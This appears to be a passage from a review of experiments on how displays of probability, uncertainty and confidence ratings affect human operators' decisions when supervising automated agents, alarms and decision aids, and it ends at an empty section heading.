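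Later work by Ann Bisantz and colleagues suggests that how finely a display divides the probability scale matters more than its format. In *Displaying uncertainty* (2005), people bought simulated stocks using displays of how likely each was to be profitable. The displays used blurred or coloured icons, phrases, numbers or combinations of these. The format made little difference, but people did better when the scale had more steps. This suggests that replacing a percentage with a red, amber or green light does harm mainly because three colours can't show small differences.

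Showing uncertainty may help even on a crowded display. Chung and Wark describe an air defence experiment by Maria Riveiro and colleagues (2014), in which 22 experienced operators identified and prioritised suspicious targets among 119. Half of the operators saw semi-transparent circles around uncertain positions and lines whose thickness showed the accuracy of readings such as altitude. This group needed fewer attempts to identify a target and found more hostile and suspect ones. But they may have found more partly because they were readier to label any target hostile or suspect, so the result needs to be compared with the number of harmless aircraft they flagged.

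Designers can't rely on people's preferences to choose a display format. Chung and Wark cite map experiments in which people preferred to see uncertainty as colour saturation, although it worked worse than other methods. In another study, people who received more detailed information made worse decisions but thought they had done better.

### Submarine displays

The Army report's second recommendation is that graphics are easier to process than numbers when people want to gauge relative uncertainty. Its main experimental evidence comes from submarines. A submarine that only listens can tell the direction of another vessel but not its distance. The crew has to work out the distance by manoeuvring and listening again, and several distances may fit what it hears.

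In *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994) displayed uncertainty about another vessel's location either in words or as an ellipse around the area where it probably was. People estimated the vessel's distance better with the ellipse, but only when the ocean was noisy and the software had modelled the conditions properly. They were about equally confident with both displays. The experiment supports using pictures rather than words for uncertain locations, but it didn't test numbers.

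In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014) tested 15 submarine officers, who had to manoeuvre until they knew enough about another vessel's position to fire a torpedo. Each officer worked through one scenario with a table of possible courses, speeds and distances, and one with the possibilities drawn on maps and graphs. They hit the target 80% of the time with the drawings and 62% with the table. The seven experts, who taught tactics, did equally well with both. The other eight, who taught subjects such as navigation, hit the target 75% of the time with the drawings, close to the experts' 84%.

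These results are weaker than they look. The paper reports 27 hits and 10 misses, a total of 37, but fifteen officers with two scenarios each make only 30 attempts. A difference between 80% and 62% in about 30 attempts could easily be due to chance, although the paper reports it as statistically significant. The drawings also contained more information than the table, because they graded every possible position and the table listed only the most likely ones.

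Still, Kirschenbaum and colleagues' explanation is plausible. They argue that a display should show uncertainty in the same form as the thing the operator has to judge, so that the operator doesn't have to convert a table into a mental map. When the officers talked through the task using the table, 31% of their remarks involved working out something that wasn't on the screen, compared with 27% when they used the drawings. By the same reasoning, a different format would suit a question about time. In an earlier experiment on when a ship would reach a pier, an animation that moved faster when the arrival time was less certain helped people in the hardest conditions, while numbers and spatial displays did not.

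A suitable display format may matter more under time pressure. Schwartz and Howell had people follow an approaching hurricane and decide when to stop collecting information and either evacuate or stay. Under time pressure, people made earlier and better decisions when they saw the storm's past positions on a graphic display instead of as numbers. The positions were certain, however, so this is evidence about maps more than about displays of uncertainty.

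### Forecasts of freezing nights

Forecasts are a good test of whether numerical probabilities help, because the usual alternative is a single best guess. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) had people manage a road maintenance company and decide each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $6,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six (about 17%). Some people saw only the forecast low temperature, while others also saw the probability of freezing.

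People who saw the probability salted more often when they should have and less often when they shouldn't have, so the improvement wasn't just response bias. They also trusted the forecast more. When the experimenters made the forecasts less accurate, people who saw only the temperature became reluctant to act on the forecasts, but those who saw the probability were less affected.

Joslyn and LeClerc also tested advice on whether to salt. The advice alone didn't improve decisions, but people who received both the advice and the probability did best. Numerical probabilities evidently didn't confuse these participants, even though they were untrained and had to act at a probability most people would consider low.

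### Dotplots

Suppose an agent expects a vehicle to arrive in 30 minutes, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the operator needs it within 35 minutes. A quantile dotplot shows the forecast as stacks of dots. To draw one with 20 dots, the software divides the possible arrival times into 20 equally likely slices and places a dot at the middle of each, stacking dots that fall close together. The operator counts 17 of the 20 dots at or before 35 minutes, which gives an 85% chance of arriving in time, close to the exact figure of 84%.

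Dotplots have the advantages of counting but don't need a separate figure for each deadline. An operator can count dots on the same plot to find the chance of arriving within 25 minutes or within 40. In an early test with bus arrival times, Matthew Kay and colleagues (2016) found that people's probability estimates varied somewhat less with 20-dot plots than with smooth curves.

The 2018 bus experiment by Fernandes and colleagues tested whether dotplots also improve decisions. People's pay depended on how long they waited and whether they missed the bus. Those who saw plots with 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted arrival time, and they decided more consistently. Graphs of the chance that the bus would have arrived by each moment worked almost as well. Text worked less well, and its effect depended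 on which probability it gave.

The improvement was small. A more serious problem for operators is that dotplots hide rare events. An outcome with a 2% chance gets one dot out of 50 and may get none out of 20. If the main danger is a 2% chance of losing the vehicle, the display should show that risk separately.

### Animated samples

An operator who has to compare two uncertain quantities may need more than a good picture of each. Suppose the agent expects a northern vehicle to arrive in 30 minutes and a southern one in 33, both with a standard deviation of 5 minutes and with independent delays. The northern vehicle will arrive first about 66% of the time, but few people could work that out from two overlapping bars.

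A hypothetical outcome plot shows the answer as an animation. Each frame shows one possible arrival time for each vehicle, which the software draws at random from its forecast. The northern vehicle arrives first in about two frames out of three, and the operator can see this without knowing any statistics.

Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar (2015) compared animations of possible results with error bars, which mark a range around an average, and with violin plots, which are widest at the most likely values. People were much more accurate with the animations when judging how reliably one quantity would exceed another. For most questions about a single quantity, all three formats worked about equally well. Alex Kale and colleagues (2019) then asked people which of two trends had produced a set of data. People who saw the possible results as an animation could recognise the right trend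 from weaker evidence than those who used static summaries.

Animation takes time, which operators may not have. After 10 frames, the share of frames in which the northern vehicle is ahead will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. After 50 frames, which take 25 seconds at two frames a second, it will be off by about 7. An event with a 2% chance has a 36% chance of never appearing in 50 frames, so people who watch briefly may underestimate rare risks, as they do when they learn from experience.

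A military experiment used ideas from both dotplots and animation, with less encouraging results. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), soldiers in virtual reality judged from camouflage whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy. In some blocks of trials, simulated software added a threat estimate, shown as either a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became steadier and more accurate as the figure came closer.

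Among the 29 soldiers analysed, neither the bar nor the dots had much effect on the overall error rate. For figures in clear camouflage who started far away, about 18% of "enemy" answers were wrong without the estimate, compared with 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots. These percentages are imprecise, but soldiers seem to have become less careful about calling someone an enemy when they had the estimate. Gardony and colleagues think the soldiers relied more on the software when they couldn't see well.

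### How people misread ranges

The Army report suggests confidence limits or ranges as an alternative to probabilities. Ranges look simple, but people misread them in several ways.

Some people read an uncertainty range as two definite values. Savelli and Joslyn (2013) showed people forecasts with an 80% range for a temperature, such as the night's low. When the range appeared as a bracket on a graph, more than a third of people thought its two ends were the day's high and the night's low, even though a key explained the graph. People who read the range as text made this mistake less often. An operator could similarly think an uncertain speed of "20 to 40 km/h" means that the vehicle will slow down to 20 and speed up to 40 on the way.

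People also treat the edge of a range as a sharp boundary. If an ellipse has an 80% chance of containing an enemy vehicle, the vehicle will be outside it one time in five, and a spot just outside is nearly as dangerous as one just inside. Drawing the edge as a line makes the two spots look very different, and readers of hurricane maps have made the same mistake with the edge of the storm's forecast path. George Newman and Brian Scholl (2012) found a related effect in bar charts of averages, where people judged values inside the bar to be more likely than values the same distance above its top. Shading that fades out gradually avoids the false edge but makes exact probabilities harder to read.

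A third mistake is to compare two averages and ignore the spread. The northern vehicle, which is expected to arrive 3 minutes earlier, has a 66% chance of arriving first when the standard deviations are 5 minutes, and a 98% chance when they are 1 minute. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2021) tested four formats with and without a mark for the average, and found that adding the mark made people discount the uncertainty slightly more.

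Confidence limits can also mislead because they often describe the average and not the next case. If a vehicle has made 100 trips averaging 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 5, the 95% confidence limits for the average are about 29 and 31 minutes. The chance that the next trip will take less than 32 minutes is only about 66%, but an operator who sees those limits might think it almost certain. The range that covers 95% of single trips is 20 to 40 minutes. Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Hullman (2020) compared the two kinds of range in charts of how well a treatment worked. People who saw the narrower limits for the average overestimated the treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it.

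Even a range of the right kind leaves out useful information. Spencer Castro and colleagues (2022) compared dotplots, smooth curves, ranges, averages and text. People made more accurate judgements with the dotplots and curves than with any of the other formats, and were also more likely to describe a strategy that took the uncertainty into account.

### Should designers replace numbers with ranges or pictures?

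The first Army recommendation looks wrong as general advice. On average, numbers work at least as well as words, most people want to receive them, and they clearly improved decisions in the road-salting experiment. Ranges are useful in place of a single predicted time or temperature, but they are a poor substitute for a numerical probability that a plan will succeed.

The advice about graphics is better, but it applies mainly to locations, times and other quantities that an operator must compare with a limit or with each other. For these, a picture can show many probabilities at once. For the chance of a single event, *Displaying uncertainty* gives little reason to expect a picture to work better than a number, except perhaps on a crowded screen. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* also reports mixed results for displays of an AI system's confidence.

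Designers also need to test how well people make decisions with a display, separately from how well they read it. Kale, Kay and Hullman asked people both to estimate how much a new player would improve a team's chances in a fantasy sports game and to decide whether to pay for that player. The formats that produced the least biased estimates didn't produce the best decisions. Many people also changed strategy during the task or used a rough visual comparison when the chart allowed an exact one.

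A row of 20 dots for each plan, with 16 filled for A and 19 for B, would show the chances of success at a glance, and the exact percentages could appear beside the rows. If the organisation has fixed the payoffs, the display could also mark the seventeenth dot in A's row to show that A becomes the better choice once that dot is filled. Joslyn and LeClerc's results favour this kind of combination, since people did best when they had both the probability and advice on what to do.

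## Simulator experiments that show uncertainty about plans and surroundings

An operator supervising an agent has to read forecasts and also judge the agent's proposals, sometimes using information the agent hasn't received. Researchers recreate this work in simulators, where they know which plan is right and can change the display without risking a vehicle. The US Army Research Laboratory designed the best-known experiments to test its SAT model, which covers an agent's plans (level 1), reasoning (level 2) and projections with their uncertainty (level 3).

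### Choosing between an agent's two plans

Participants in these experiments direct six unmanned vehicles (two in the air, two on the ground and two at sea) that defend a military base. For each mission, the agent recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as a back-up. Participants also receive four messages, two of which matter for the mission. Plan A is right in five missions out of eight. In the other three, Plan B is better because of information the agent doesn't have, such as new intelligence or a change in what the commander wants. Participants can catch these errors, but they have to work out for themselves whether the new information undermines Plan A.

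Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, gave each participant eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasoning, as text and as a pie chart whose wedges showed how heavily the agent had weighed speed, sensor coverage and other factors. The third added projections and marked what the agent was unsure of, using see-through wedges, see-through vehicle icons and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

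The results appear in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian military. The first row below is derived from the increases reported in the review, and the last column from the ratio of five good recommendations to three bad ones.

| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | All choices correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
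| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning, projections and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who always chose Plan A would have been right 63% of the time, so participants who saw only the plans gained little from the messages. Seeing the reasoning helped participants accept good advice and reject bad advice. The third display raised correct rejections by another 14 percentage points but hardly changed the hit rate, so the improvement was more than a response bias toward rejecting advice. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these averages, rises from 0.8 to 1.6 to 2.1 across the three displays.

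Published accounts differ on the third display's effect. Bhaskara reports a statistically significant increase in correct rejections. Cha and colleagues, two of whom worked on the experiment, write that the display had a minimal effect compared with reasoning alone. Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. Over all missions the gain is only about six points, and nearly all of it comes from the missions in which the agent was wrong. Each participant saw three of those per display, so the 14-point gain in correct rejections amounts to less than half a mission per person.

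The benefit also depends on the agent being wrong unusually often. If its recommendations were right 95% of the time and participants kept the same hit and correct rejection rates, they would choose correctly in 86% of missions with the reasoning and 89% with the third display. They would do better by accepting every recommendation. Real operators would probably accept more advice as they learned how good the agent was, but an experiment with a fixed error rate can't show how much more.

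Participants said they trusted the agent's suggestions more with the third display than with the first, although the agent was no more reliable. But by the rates in the table, they accepted slightly fewer of its recommendations (63% compared with 64%). They also made better choices, although the questionnaire alone might have suggested over-reliance. Their workload and decision times didn't increase.

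### Does uncertainty help once projections are there?

Mercado and colleagues had added projections and uncertainty together. In a follow-up, *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) added them one at a time. Each of 53 students used one display with the agent's reasoning, one that also showed projections, and one that showed reasoning, projections and uncertainty. The agent was again wrong in three of eight missions.

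The team also redesigned the screen. In the first experiment, participants had made little use of the map and had to look back and forth between separate pie charts to compare the plans. The new screen had four scales, for time, sensor coverage, fuel and general capability. Each plan had a circle on every scale, and a higher circle meant a better result. The scales that the agent weighted most heavily were wider and further to the left.

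To show uncertainty, the designers faded vehicles on the map and replaced filled circles with hollow ones. Yellow text in line with the circles gave the cause of the uncertainty and the assumption the agent had made to work around it. In one mission, for example, the length of a search was uncertain, and the agent had assumed that the missing man would be found quickly.

The number of correct choices rose across the three displays (F(2,104) = 10.31). The F statistic compares the differences between displays with the variation expected by chance. If the displays made no difference, a value this high would occur less than once in 10,000 times. We can't tell from this result which addition helped, and both significant contrasts the team reported are comparisons with the reasoning-only display. Participants accepted more good advice and rejected more bad advice with the full display than with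 reasoning alone, but the projections could account for much of that gain.

Later summaries give uncertainty more credit than this. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, write that uncertainty information improved performance, most clearly in correct rejections. Cha and colleagues describe the improvement with uncertainty as the main finding. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports only that performance was highest with the fullest display. Another difficulty is that Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, describe the three displays differently, as basic information, then reasoning, then uncertainty, with no separate step for projections.

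Marking uncertainty probably helps people reject bad plans somewhat more often, since correct rejections were highest with the fullest display in both experiments. It is unknown how much of that improvement comes from marking uncertainty. In the air traffic study by Bass, Baumgart and Shepley, where people judged whether aircraft would conflict, adding projections to a display of uncertainty brought no significant gain. Projections and uncertainty information may help partly in the same way, by prompting people to think about how a plan could turn out.

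The students took a few seconds longer to answer with the full display than with reasoning alone, but they didn't report a higher workload. The delay was small for a mission that allowed two minutes for planning, though it would matter to someone trying to avoid a collision.

They also found the full display the least usable of the three, and the one with projections but no uncertainty the most usable. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), who also used a focus group, report in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* that performance rose but usability appeared to fall when they showed uncertainty. A designer who chose by these usability ratings would have rejected the full display, even though people made their best decisions with it.

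Participants trusted the agent's analysis most when they saw its uncertainty, but trusted its suggestions most when they saw projections without uncertainty. This could be reasonable, since someone who learns that the agent had to guess how long a search would take may think better of its analysis but be less ready to follow its recommendation. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) summarize the findings more simply in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, saying that trust rose with transparency but that adding uncertainty did not raise it further.

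These results all come from university students using a simplified version of an interface intended for military personnel. Trained operators might gain less because they may already know which messages should change a plan. The expert submarine officers likewise gained less from better displays.

### What a faded vehicle tells the operator

None of these displays gave a probability. A hollow circle on the time scale shows that Plan A's arrival time is in doubt, but not whether the chance of arriving in time is 80% or 60%. An operator who had to decide whether A's chance of success was above 84% couldn't tell from the circle.

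The students didn't need a probability, because every mission had a right answer that anyone who understood the messages could work out. The marks mainly helped by showing them where to look. If the display flags fog and a message then reports clear air, the operator can see at once that the message is relevant to the plan.

A mark could also help simply by signalling that Plan A is more likely to be wrong. Suppose marks appear in half of the missions, and Plan A is wrong in five out of eight marked missions but only one out of eight unmarked ones. Someone who never read a message could choose B whenever they saw a mark and A otherwise, and be right 75% of the time, compared with 63% for always choosing A. Experimenters can rule this out by making marks equally common in missions where Plan A is right and missions where it is wrong. Any improvement must then come from people connecting the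 marked item with the news.

Outside a simulator, an agent can mark only the gaps in its information that it can detect. It can flag fog as a problem when its weather report is incomplete, but it can't flag a change in the commander's wishes if none of its data indicates one. Operators who learn to check less carefully when nothing is faded could miss the kind of error that these experiments used.

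Cha and colleagues conclude that marking an outcome as uncertain without giving a value is useful, especially if the display explains why it is uncertain. The follow-up is consistent with that, but it had no display with numerical probabilities for comparison, and it always showed the faded icons with the text. It therefore doesn't test the 2014 Army report's advice to avoid numerical probabilities or to prefer graphics. The sentence giving the cause may have produced most of the effect.

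### A robot in an infantry squad

The Army laboratory also designed displays for a robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. The robot chooses its own actions, and the soldiers need to keep track of what it is doing. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students watched a simulated robot travel along a route. One group saw only the robot's current status, another also saw its reasoning, and a third saw projections and uncertainty as well.

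The experimenters asked participants questions about the robot and its surroundings, and found no significant difference between the groups' answers. With about 15 people in each group, they could have detected only a large difference. Trust rose during the experiment only in the group that saw reasoning without projections or uncertainty. A short conference paper on the work, *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), says that people with more information trusted the robot more, but in the longer report trust did not rise steadily with the amount of information.

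Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues then ran a larger comparison in which every participant used four displays while also watching the scene for threats. The displays added projections and uncertainty in separate steps. Red blocks showed the robot's expected resource use, so one solid block and one faint block meant that use would be low but might be moderate. If a hazard's location was uncertain, the hazard's icon had a larger, fainter patch around it.

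When the simulation paused for questions, participants were better at explaining the robot's actions and predicting what would happen next if they had seen projections as well as reasoning. Adding uncertainty brought no further improvement, and scores with this fullest display didn't differ significantly from those with any other, even the one that showed only status. Trust followed much the same pattern.

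Bhaskara interprets this as a sign that too much information can overwhelm people. That may be right, although participants reported the same workload with all four displays. The test also had little chance of showing a benefit from the uncertainty display, because participants could answer its questions (what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen) without knowing how sure the robot was. They had no plan to accept or reject, so the result is weak evidence about operators who must make that decision. Barnes and colleagues reviewed this work together with the two-plan experiments and call the benefit of adding uncertainty to projections unclear, especially for the squad robot.

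### How old is the report?

Julia Wright and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of showing operators the age of an agent's evidence, which they often need to know. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages from commanders. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a different route. Some participants saw only the recommendation, others also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and others saw both the reason and how long ago the agent had received the report.

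In the first experiment, participants had information only about the original route. Giving them a reason for a recommendation reduced the number of bad recommendations they accepted. Adding the time of the report cancelled this benefit, although it should have helped, since an hour-old report of fog is weaker evidence than a fresh one. The number of good recommendations that participants rejected was about the same in all three groups.

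In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons did not clearly help them overall. Those who described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the others when the agent gave its reasons, with or without the time. The laboratory's researchers think the time was hard to interpret. Participants had no way to know whether fog in that town usually lasts for twenty minutes or all day, so they could infer from "1 hour" that something might have changed, but not how likely that was. With a message such as "fog here has usually cleared after an hour", they would not have to estimate that likelihood themselves.

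### Cars that show when they are unsure

Driving simulators allow cleaner tests because experimenters can give two groups the same automated car and show its uncertainty to only one. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) did this with 59 Swedish drivers in simulated snow. One group saw a continuous display of the uncertainty about the car's ability to drive itself. These drivers took control faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

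Johanna Beller, Martin Heesen and Mark Vollrath (2013) used a simpler display, a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol kept a longer time to collision. They also understood better that the system could fail, and trusted it more than drivers without the symbol did, whereas Helldin and colleagues found that showing uncertainty lowered trust. People can evidently use a display of uncertainty well whether it raises or lowers their trust.

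Alexander Kunze and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, combined an animated heartbeat with a number to show the uncertainty of a car's automation. Drivers worked on a visual search task while the car drove. Drivers with the display shifted their attention as the uncertainty changed, were more aware of the situation before an emergency, and took over more safely. But the display raised their workload and interfered with the search task, partly because both were visual. Similarly, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, an earlier study found that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets more accurately but made the task slower and more demanding.

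These are the clearest results in favour of showing uncertainty, but the drivers' decision was easier than a choice between plans. They needed to know when to look up and get ready, and a rough signal is enough for that. An operator watching several vehicles could also use a rough signal to decide which one to check first. The signal must also come before the trouble to be useful. In a simulator, the experimenter can make the displayed uncertainty rise as the car approaches a situation it can't handle, but a real car may fail while displaying low uncertainty.

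### Why reviews of transparency don't settle the question

Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir (2024) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. They found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance. It usually did so without adding workload when people were responding to an agent's proposals or supervising the agent. The effects varied with the task and the type of agent.

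This supports giving operators more information about an agent, but uncertainty is only one part of it. Experimenters usually add information to their displays in layers, with uncertainty last, if they include it at all. Of the five sets of studies that Bhaskara reviewed, three used predictions as the third layer, one used uncertainty, and one used the time of a report. An average across such studies mostly reflects the benefit of explaining the agent's reasoning, the only addition they shared.

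More information can also worsen performance. In one of Wright's earlier experiments, participants planned routes for a team of soldiers and a robot while trying to save fuel. Those who saw a graph of each route's effect on total resource use along with the reasoning used more fuel than those who saw only the reasoning.

In a 2023 study by Shayne Loft and colleagues, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people chose unmanned vehicles for missions with help from an imperfect decision aid, and could check its advice with a calculator for a small penalty. Those with the more transparent aid checked less often, but their decisions were no more accurate. They may have treated the explanation as a substitute for checking, which saves effort but is risky if the explanation rests on the same mistake as the advice.

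The benefits may also depend on how much the automation does. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant operation. In the first two, where automation controlled individual components, transparency improved performance. In the third, where automation ran whole procedures and had its own agent displays, the improvement didn't appear.

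## Experiments that attach a confidence rating to each piece of advice

The displays in the Army's simulators showed uncertainty together with reasoning and projections, so it is hard to tell how much the uncertainty information contributed. A confidence rating is easier to test because experimenters can show it to only one group and keep the rest of the screen the same for everyone.

### Pilots and icing

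The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated graph of its confidence.

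Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. The ratings therefore seem to have reduced over-reliance. But Tatasciore and colleagues point out that some pilots reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, which meant they rejected it even when it was right.

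Following the aid only when its confidence was high was a sensible rule, because the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. If the two ratings were equally common and there were only two possible responses, a pilot with no other information would be right 57% of the time by always following the aid. Choosing the other response whenever confidence was low would raise that to 82%. However, a designer who knew that low-confidence advice was wrong three times out of four could have the aid reverse it, and pilots would get the same benefit without seeing a rating.

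### Graded alarms

An alarm is also a piece of advice, since it recommends that someone act. Designers usually set alarms to go off at weak signs of trouble so that they rarely miss a real fault. This produces many false alarms, and people start to ignore the alarm altogether. A graded alarm has at least one intermediate level, such as a yellow warning of a possible fault, and turns red only when the evidence is stronger.

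Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared a simple alarm with a graded one in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did sums to order supplies while the alarm system inspected containers for faults. Those with the simple alarm responded to about two-thirds of its alerts. The graded alarm gave either a red alarm, which was right 88% of the time, or a warning, which was right 29% of the time. Participants who used it responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the warnings. The graded alarm led to fewer wrong decisions and more completed orders.

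Some participants could check a container before deciding. Those with the simple alarm checked 92% of its alerts, while those with the graded alarm checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the red alarms. The graded alarm group therefore had more time for orders, and they made no more mistakes than the simple alarm group. This supports using ratings to direct attention.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk), a follow-up with 44 students, added an alarm with four levels, counting the green light for "no fault". All three systems raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. Participants couldn't check the containers, so how often they responded to each kind of alert approximately determines the wrong decisions in the last column.

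| Alarm system | Alerts (share that were right) | Responses | Wrong decisions per 100 containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68 red (43%) | 38 | 35 |
| Three levels | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow | 23 |
| Four levels | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow | 18 |

The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The systems didn't differ significantly in how many faults people missed, which is usually the more dangerous mistake, or in how many orders people completed.

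People with four levels ignored nearly all of the yellow warnings and responded to most of the other alerts, as if the system had only two levels. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that a simple alarm with a stricter threshold might work just as well. In later tests, people using such an alarm missed fewer faults than people using the graded systems, even though the alarm itself missed more, because they responded every time it went off. Part of the benefit of graded alarms may come from a better threshold rather than from the extra information.

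### A rating on each of 200 missions

The fullest test of confidence ratings is a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, in which 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles on each of 200 missions. The right choice depended on the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of being seen, on how much each of these mattered, and on conditions such as rain. The aid recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to accept or reject its advice, and then learned whether they and the aid had been right.

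For 67 of the students, the aid also labeled its advice "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The students learned in training that advice with these labels was right 90% and 60% of the time. In every 100 missions, the aid used each label 50 times, and it was right in 45 of the "highly confident" missions and 30 of the "somewhat confident" ones.

The ratings had no significant overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or how usable people found the system. Students who saw the ratings had a hit rate of 89% and a correct rejection rate of 72%, compared with 88% and 73% for those who didn't. By these figures, both groups were correct on between 84% and 85% of their decisions.

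The same students also used the display with and without bar charts showing how the aid had scored each vehicle. These explanations raised the hit rate from 86% to 91% and barely changed the correct rejection rate. The *Correction* that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft published in 2025 only swaps the labels of those two hit rates in a table. The researchers found no sign that the ratings and explanations worked better together, though they had expected a low rating to prompt people to study the explanation.

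The students did pay attention to the ratings. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer to decide, reported a higher workload and rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong. The effects on the two kinds of mission roughly cancelled each other out in the overall averages.

### How far the students were from ideal

The table below compares the published averages with the performance of an ideal operator, a comparison that Tatasciore and colleagues did not make. The hit rates, correct rejection rates, d′ and actual criteria are theirs. The other rows are calculated from these figures, on the assumption that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

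| | Somewhat confident (60%) | Highly confident (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| All decisions correct | 81.8% | 88.3% |
| Correct if always accepting | 60% | 90% |
| Actual criterion (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Ideal criterion | −0.22 | −1.22 |

The students' criterion was almost exactly right when the aid was somewhat confident, but when it was highly confident they were much too sceptical and would have done slightly better by accepting everything. An ideal operator would have moved the criterion by 1.00 between the two kinds of mission, but the students moved it by only 0.30.

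The students are more likely to have adjusted too little to the high rating than to have been careful because they thought following wrong advice was worse than missing good advice. A criterion of −0.53 would be ideal for highly confident advice if accepting wrong advice were about 3.5 times as bad as rejecting right advice. But someone with those priorities should have used a criterion of about +0.45 when the aid was somewhat confident, which is far stricter than the one the students used.

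The comparison is rough, because each student saw only ten highly confident recommendations that were wrong. The case for accepting all highly confident advice also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Out of every 100 highly confident recommendations, the students rejected about eight that were right and accepted about four that were wrong, while someone who accepted everything would accept ten that were wrong. The students' approach was better if accepting wrong advice is more than about 1.3 times as bad as rejecting right advice. An operator who could lose a vehicle by following bad advice should therefore keep checking highly confident recommendations.

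The lack of an overall benefit is weak evidence against ratings, because an experiment with 131 students could not reliably detect even the gain an ideal operator would get from them. The students shifted their criterion only slightly, which is better evidence that they used the ratings inefficiently.

The ratings could also have saved time. In 20 practice missions without the aid, the students chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. The aid was more accurate than the students when it was highly confident and much less accurate when it was not. Yet they spent more than ten seconds on a typical highly confident recommendation. An operator with other vehicles to watch could have used that time to watch them, which might matter more than a small change in accuracy.

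### Avoiding ship collisions

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) also found no benefit from confidence ratings. In its second experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship to avoid another vessel, using an aid that recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The aid recommended a turn in 32 of the 40 scenarios, and 24 of those recommendations were correct. Half of the students saw the aid's confidence as a percentage.

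The experimenters made the aid less confident and less accurate on harder problems, where a left turn and a right turn were almost equally safe. The last column covers both groups of students.

| Problem | Displayed confidence | Advice right | Students followed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

Students who saw confidence ratings followed 75% of the recommended turns, compared with 72% for those who didn't. The ratings also made no significant difference to safety or trust. When the aid was wrong, 61% of students who saw ratings followed it, compared with 51% of the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. A Bayesian test of the overall rates gave fairly weak support for the view that ratings have no effect, since the results were about three times as likely if that were true as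 if ratings had an effect.

The ratings in this experiment had good discrimination but poor calibration. A student who took ratings of 65% and 80% literally would see only a modest difference, but advice rated 65% was often wrong, while advice rated 80% was never wrong. The best use of the display was to follow every recommendation rated 75% or higher, but the students would have had to discover this themselves within 40 scenarios.

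Students without ratings also followed the advice less on difficult problems. They had evidently found other clues to when it was unreliable, so the ratings could add less. Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely more on the aid on difficult problems. They think students instead noticed its errors on those problems and lost trust in it, or were too confident in their own judgement.

Explaining the aid in advance may have worked better. In the first experiment, the instructions said that the aid took account of the collision rules, which normally call for a right turn. Students followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier study without this explanation. However, the aid in the earlier study didn't take account of the rules, so the explanation was not the only difference.

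### When a rating can change the decision

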